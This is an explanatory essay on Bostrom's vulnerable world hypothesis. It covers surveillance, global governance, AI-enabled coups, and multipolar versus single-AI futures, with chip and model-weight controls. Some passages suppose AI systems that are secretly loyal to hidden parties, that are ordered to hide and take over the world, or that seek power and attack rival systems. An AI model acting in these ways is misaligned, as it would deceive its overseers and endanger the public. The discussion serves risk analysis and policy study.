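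### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing good enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a "high-tech panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and forwards anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only in places that have sensors, which include most buildings and cars. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use the system.

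Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, the total would be $1.15 trillion, still about 1 per cent. The system would be affordable at $140 per person, but Bostrom does not claim that anyone could build it for that now. He adds that it might save money overall by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

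False alarms would be a serious problem. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 worldwide each day, officers would receive about 820,000 false alarms. If 100 people were preparing attacks and the software flagged all of them, only about one alarm in 8,000 would be genuine. Officers would have to check every alarm quickly and almost never dismiss a real one.

How reliable policing has to be depends on the weapon. Suppose 8,000 people worldwide each attempted an attack, which matches Bostrom's guess of one willing person in a million. If the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would succeed. Civilization could survive the loss of eight cities, but perhaps not eight releases of a pathogen that could kill billions. For a 90 per cent chance that nobody succeeded, the police could miss only about one attempt in 76,000 on average.

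Bostrom thinks states could already protect themselves against a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities by making full use of existing surveillance technology. He says how well this works depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from permitted activities. Biological attacks are probably hard to detect this way, because a virologist making a dangerous virus may look much like one making a vaccine, whereas a camera could easily spot somebody assembling a large bomb.

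A narrower policy might require tags only for people on a list of suspects, or bar those people from buying certain equipment. Bostrom also imagines a much harsher policy of imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He expects the public would support this after attackers had destroyed a few great cities.

A government that waited for such an attack might be too late, since the panopticon would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

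### A world authority

Even perfect policing at home would not stop governments from attacking one another. It might make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. Bostrom's answer is global governance that could forbid all states to use the dangerous technology destructively and inspect them to check that they comply.

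Some Type-1 vulnerabilities would require both policing and global governance. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. For the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the authority that compelled it to cooperate could be one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency, rather than a democratic world government.

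Bostrom uses the Cold War as evidence that governments may not cooperate in time even when they can see the danger. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and disarmament would have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but they agreed only to limited reductions. He also mentions a success, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Ozone depletion was probably an easier problem, because industry could develop substitutes and no country relied on those chemicals for its security.

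### Abuse, lasting tyranny and the transition

Bostrom grants several of the main objections to more surveillance and global governance. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could force its beliefs on everyone else, and people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unusual.

A world government would also be a single point of failure. Today, people can escape a bad government by moving abroad, and other countries can show that a different system works better. If people with a harmful ideology took control of a world government, they might never allow the experiments that would prove them wrong.

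A small yearly risk becomes a large one over a long period, and this is as true of tyranny as of attacks. If a world authority had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling under permanent tyranny, the risk would be about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Nobody knows the real figure, but a government that creates a panopticon to avoid a small yearly risk of devastation has to be confident that it isn't accepting a larger yearly risk of permanent oppression.

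Trying to create a dominant power could itself cause a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will try to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly on highly advanced AI. They could begin by spying on the project and secretly damaging its software, then attack its power supply, and in the worst case fire missiles at its data centres. The paper proposes an escalation ladder to keep such conflicts limited, but the danger would be greatest just before one side gained dominance.

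Bostrom's partial answer to the danger of abuse is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to agree before the surveillance system could operate, and each would see only the information it needed. However, these safeguards rely on the parties staying independent, which could be difficult if one of them became able to watch the others. Bostrom also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a government from rushing out a worse one during a crisis. He acknowledges that other governments might copy even a well-run system without its safeguards.

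### Concentrated power through AI

The need for many people's cooperation has always limited what rulers could do. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that a small group able to give such work to AI systems would no longer have to persuade all those people that its aims were acceptable.

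Hadshar describes three ways power could become concentrated. A small group might use AI to seize control of a government or another institution. AI companies might become so rich that they provided most of the government's revenue, leaving it with less reason to care about ordinary workers. People might also lose the ability to understand what was happening and organize against it, especially if they got their news and advice from systems that the powerful controlled. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which matters most, and she particularly worries that the three could reinforce one another.

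Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to take part, but an automated army might obey whoever controlled it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to someone else, or a few officials might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. Forethought, the research organization that published it, thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that they could succeed even in established democracies.

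The report recommends rules against misuse, checks for secret loyalties, and buying AI for vital government systems from several independent suppliers. It also recommends that AI projects share their best systems with multiple stakeholders. This is compatible with preventing the wide spread of dangerous models if only a few accountable institutions, such as courts and parliaments, get access. Releasing a model to everyone would reduce the risk of a coup, but it would also give the model's abilities to the apocalyptic residual.

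Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests on reasoning about what future AI systems could do. 80,000 Hours, the careers organization that published Hadshar's article, considers the problem among the world's most pressing, but advises most people not to work on it directly yet, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

This concern applies to the panopticon. AI would make mass surveillance cheap enough to guard against small groups outside the government, but the small group in charge would also need fewer people to cooperate.

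### Few powerful actors or many?

The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* supposes that engineers build extremely capable AI systems that obey their owners. It argues that as more people acquire systems that can improve themselves, somebody will eventually order one to hide, develop new weapons and take over the world. It also argues that whoever attacks first will probably win, which would give each owner a reason to attack before the others, even though all of them would be better off if nobody attacked.

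The essay concludes that humanity could survive with a handful of these systems controlled by a few governments, but "not indefinitely". It compares this to nuclear weapons, which the world has survived so far with only nine states having them. Its author hopes that the first people to control such AI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, enforce it with as little violence as possible and share the benefits.

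This argument depends on what weapons turn out to be possible. In a footnote, the essay summarizes similar reasoning by Eli Tyre, who holds that the danger requires a form of attack that can be developed cheaply or secretly and that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side. If attacks took years to prepare in plain view, or defence were easier, many more owners could coexist.

The opposing view is that civilization is safer when power is divided. An organism survives the death of any one cell, while the empires of Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan did not long outlast their founders. During the first COVID-19 lockdowns, food stayed on the shelves because many people and companies adapted separately. On this view, even a malicious AI system is not a serious danger as long as everyone else is much more powerful.

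The argument for dispersing power is good for kinds of power that other people can outweigh, such as money and armies. One army among a hundred equal ones cannot conquer the other 99. But the argument is poor for contagious pathogens, because dividing biological skill among a hundred groups would not make each group's virus a hundredth as deadly.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, argues more modestly that worlds with many powerful AI systems deserve more attention. It lists the small-kills-all problem among the dangers of such worlds and weighs these against the dangers of a single AI authority, which could impose one set of values permanently, attract ruthless people to compete for its leadership, and give attackers a single all-important target. Fewer independent people would test its systems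 for signs of deception, and rival states might start a war if they thought a takeover was near.

The essay also suggests making a world of many systems safer by dividing software into parts that each have only the access they need, so that breaking into one does not open the rest. The operating system core seL4 works this way, with mathematical proof that its parts stay separate, and vehicles using it withstood hackers in a DARPA test. Another suggestion is AI agents that can read each other's code to check that the other side will keep a promise before agreeing to it. These ideas could help against hacking and broken agreements, but would do little against a pathogen. The Foresight Institute funds projects of this kind, so it has an interest in them looking promising.

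### The polarity problem

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI system or several would shape the future, a question they call the "polarity problem". They tentatively judge that several would be safer than one. They consider systems that pursue their own goals and seek power, whereas *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers systems that obey people.

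In the main example, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people might protect themselves by joining a coalition, as small states do.

With 20 independent systems, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one is friendly, but at least one is also almost certainly hostile. If any hostile system could kill everyone by itself, 20 systems would be far more dangerous than one. Having many systems is therefore safer in this example only if the friendly ones can protect people from the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognize a related danger, that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems, and say that a single system might be safer if such wars were likely enough.

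To estimate whether one system would defeat the rest, they use three lengths of time. A is the time the leading system needs to prepare an attack, D is the time its rival needs to prepare a defence, and L is how far the rival lags behind. The leader wins if

A < L + D

If an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 days, and the rival lags the leader by 60 days, the leader is almost certain to win, because it can attack before its rival has finished developing. If an attack takes 30 days and the lag is only 15, the rival will probably have its defence ready after 18 days. Allowing for some uncertainty in all three times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the leader's chance of winning in this case at about 0.3 per cent. The time a system needs to become powerful makes no difference in this model, because they assume it is the same for both sides.

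Additional rivals make domination harder, since the leader has to defeat all of them. A system may also be unsure whether it is in the lead, and it risks retaliation or a loss of trade if its attack fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect both kinds of uncertainty to encourage defence, so they recommend measures that make it more likely that several systems survive.

Their model covers attacks that permanently disempower a particular rival, but not attacks that spread to everyone by themselves, where more actors would mean more danger. The table compares the two using invented probabilities. In the middle column, the leader tries to defeat every rival and has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding against each. In the last column, every actor has a 1 per cent chance of releasing something that devastates the world. All the probabilities are independent.

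| Number of actors | Chance the leader dominates | Chance that somebody devastates the world |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 2% |
| 11 | 35% | 10% |
| 101 | 0.003% | 64% |

People who want few powerful actors often fear that one of many would destroy the world, while people who want many often fear that one would dominate it. Both fears can be justified. The safest number of actors depends on which weapons exist and can differ between kinds of power. A country could spread political and economic power among many parties, courts and companies, and still let only a few laboratories handle the most dangerous pathogens.

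### Licences, chips and model weights

Despite his interest in general solutions, Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to start with limited measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biology, governments could track important equipment, check the backgrounds of laboratory staff and require suppliers to verify their customers. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people owned machines for making it. Bostrom points out that someone refused access in one country can currently look for another with laxer rules, and that existing controls focus on samples of microbes when information is increasingly the greater danger.

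*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes controlling access to AI much as governments control the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence identifying the chips and the buyer, and would have to report any resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. The chips could also check their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known points, and shut down if they were in the wrong country. Some might need regular permission from the supplier to keep working.

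These controls are practical because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* also cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But as Toner observes, matching an older model gets cheaper every year. Chip controls are therefore probably better at delaying a terrorist group's access to the newest capabilities than at permanently denying it older ones.

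Controlling chips would not help much if anyone could download a dangerous model, so *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes stronger protection for the parameters, or weights, of unpublished models. This protection is meant to stop terrorists and disloyal employees but not the intelligence services of major powers. Keeping those services out could take years and would drive away many foreign researchers. The paper also calls for an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

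Companies would also check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the riskiest capabilities. A virologist with a legitimate reason could get access, and the company could withdraw it after signs of misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making developers partly liable for serious misuse instead of licensing them, because good practice changes quickly and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. But liability is a weak incentive against the worst outcomes because companies' losses are limited, as Manheim points out.

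Access controls can create the concentration of power that other people fear. If chips needed regular permission to work, whoever granted it could disable the chips of a rival company or a political opponent. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before any chips were disabled would reduce this danger, but would also slow the controls in an emergency.

### Why agreement gets harder with numbers

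If every party has to reach a separate agreement with every other, n parties need n(n − 1)/2 agreements. Ten parties need 45 agreements, while 100 parties need 4,950, or 110 times as many.

A treaty avoids most of this bargaining because everyone accepts the same text. About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, enough to form roughly 18,000 pairs. Each member without nuclear weapons makes an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check its nuclear material, so these members don't have to inspect one another.

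A shared treaty reduces the number of negotiations but not the number of members who might cheat. If each member had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them would do so would be 90 per cent in a group of ten, but only 37 per cent in a group of 100. Inspections help by making cheating riskier and giving other states time to respond.

Supplier controls do not need the buyers' agreement. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear exports. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement, does the same for materials usable in chemical or biological weapons. If five countries make an essential part, an agreement among them involves only ten pairs of countries, however many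 others want to buy it.

These controls weaken when production spreads or a supplier cheats. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold equipment and designs for enriching uranium to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Biological weapons are even harder to control this way, because ordinary medical laboratories all over the world use much of the same equipment needed to make them.

Rivals can still cooperate when both fear what a third party might do. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to help secure its nuclear and chemical weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China and the United States could share a similar interest in keeping AI chips away from terrorists. But terrorist groups don't sign treaties, so each government would still have to enforce the rules on people within its own borders.

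### Binding rules and US–China talks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the treaty most relevant to a small group with a pathogen. It bans biological weapons and obliges its members to prevent anyone on their territory from making them, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has an international body that inspects factories and oversaw the destruction of declared stockpiles.

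No comparable treaty exists for AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it mainly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not cover national defence. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell there, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but as of October 2026 the United States had no equivalent federal law.

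American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that did not provide for inspections. The two governments have continued to discuss AI, but as of October 2026 neither had accepted a binding limit on the models its companies may build or publish.

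Countries might accept a ban on publishing the weights of virologist-level models more readily than a limit on building such models, because each country could keep its own. The ban would still need to cover every country able to train one, since one published copy would be enough to spread the capability everywhere.
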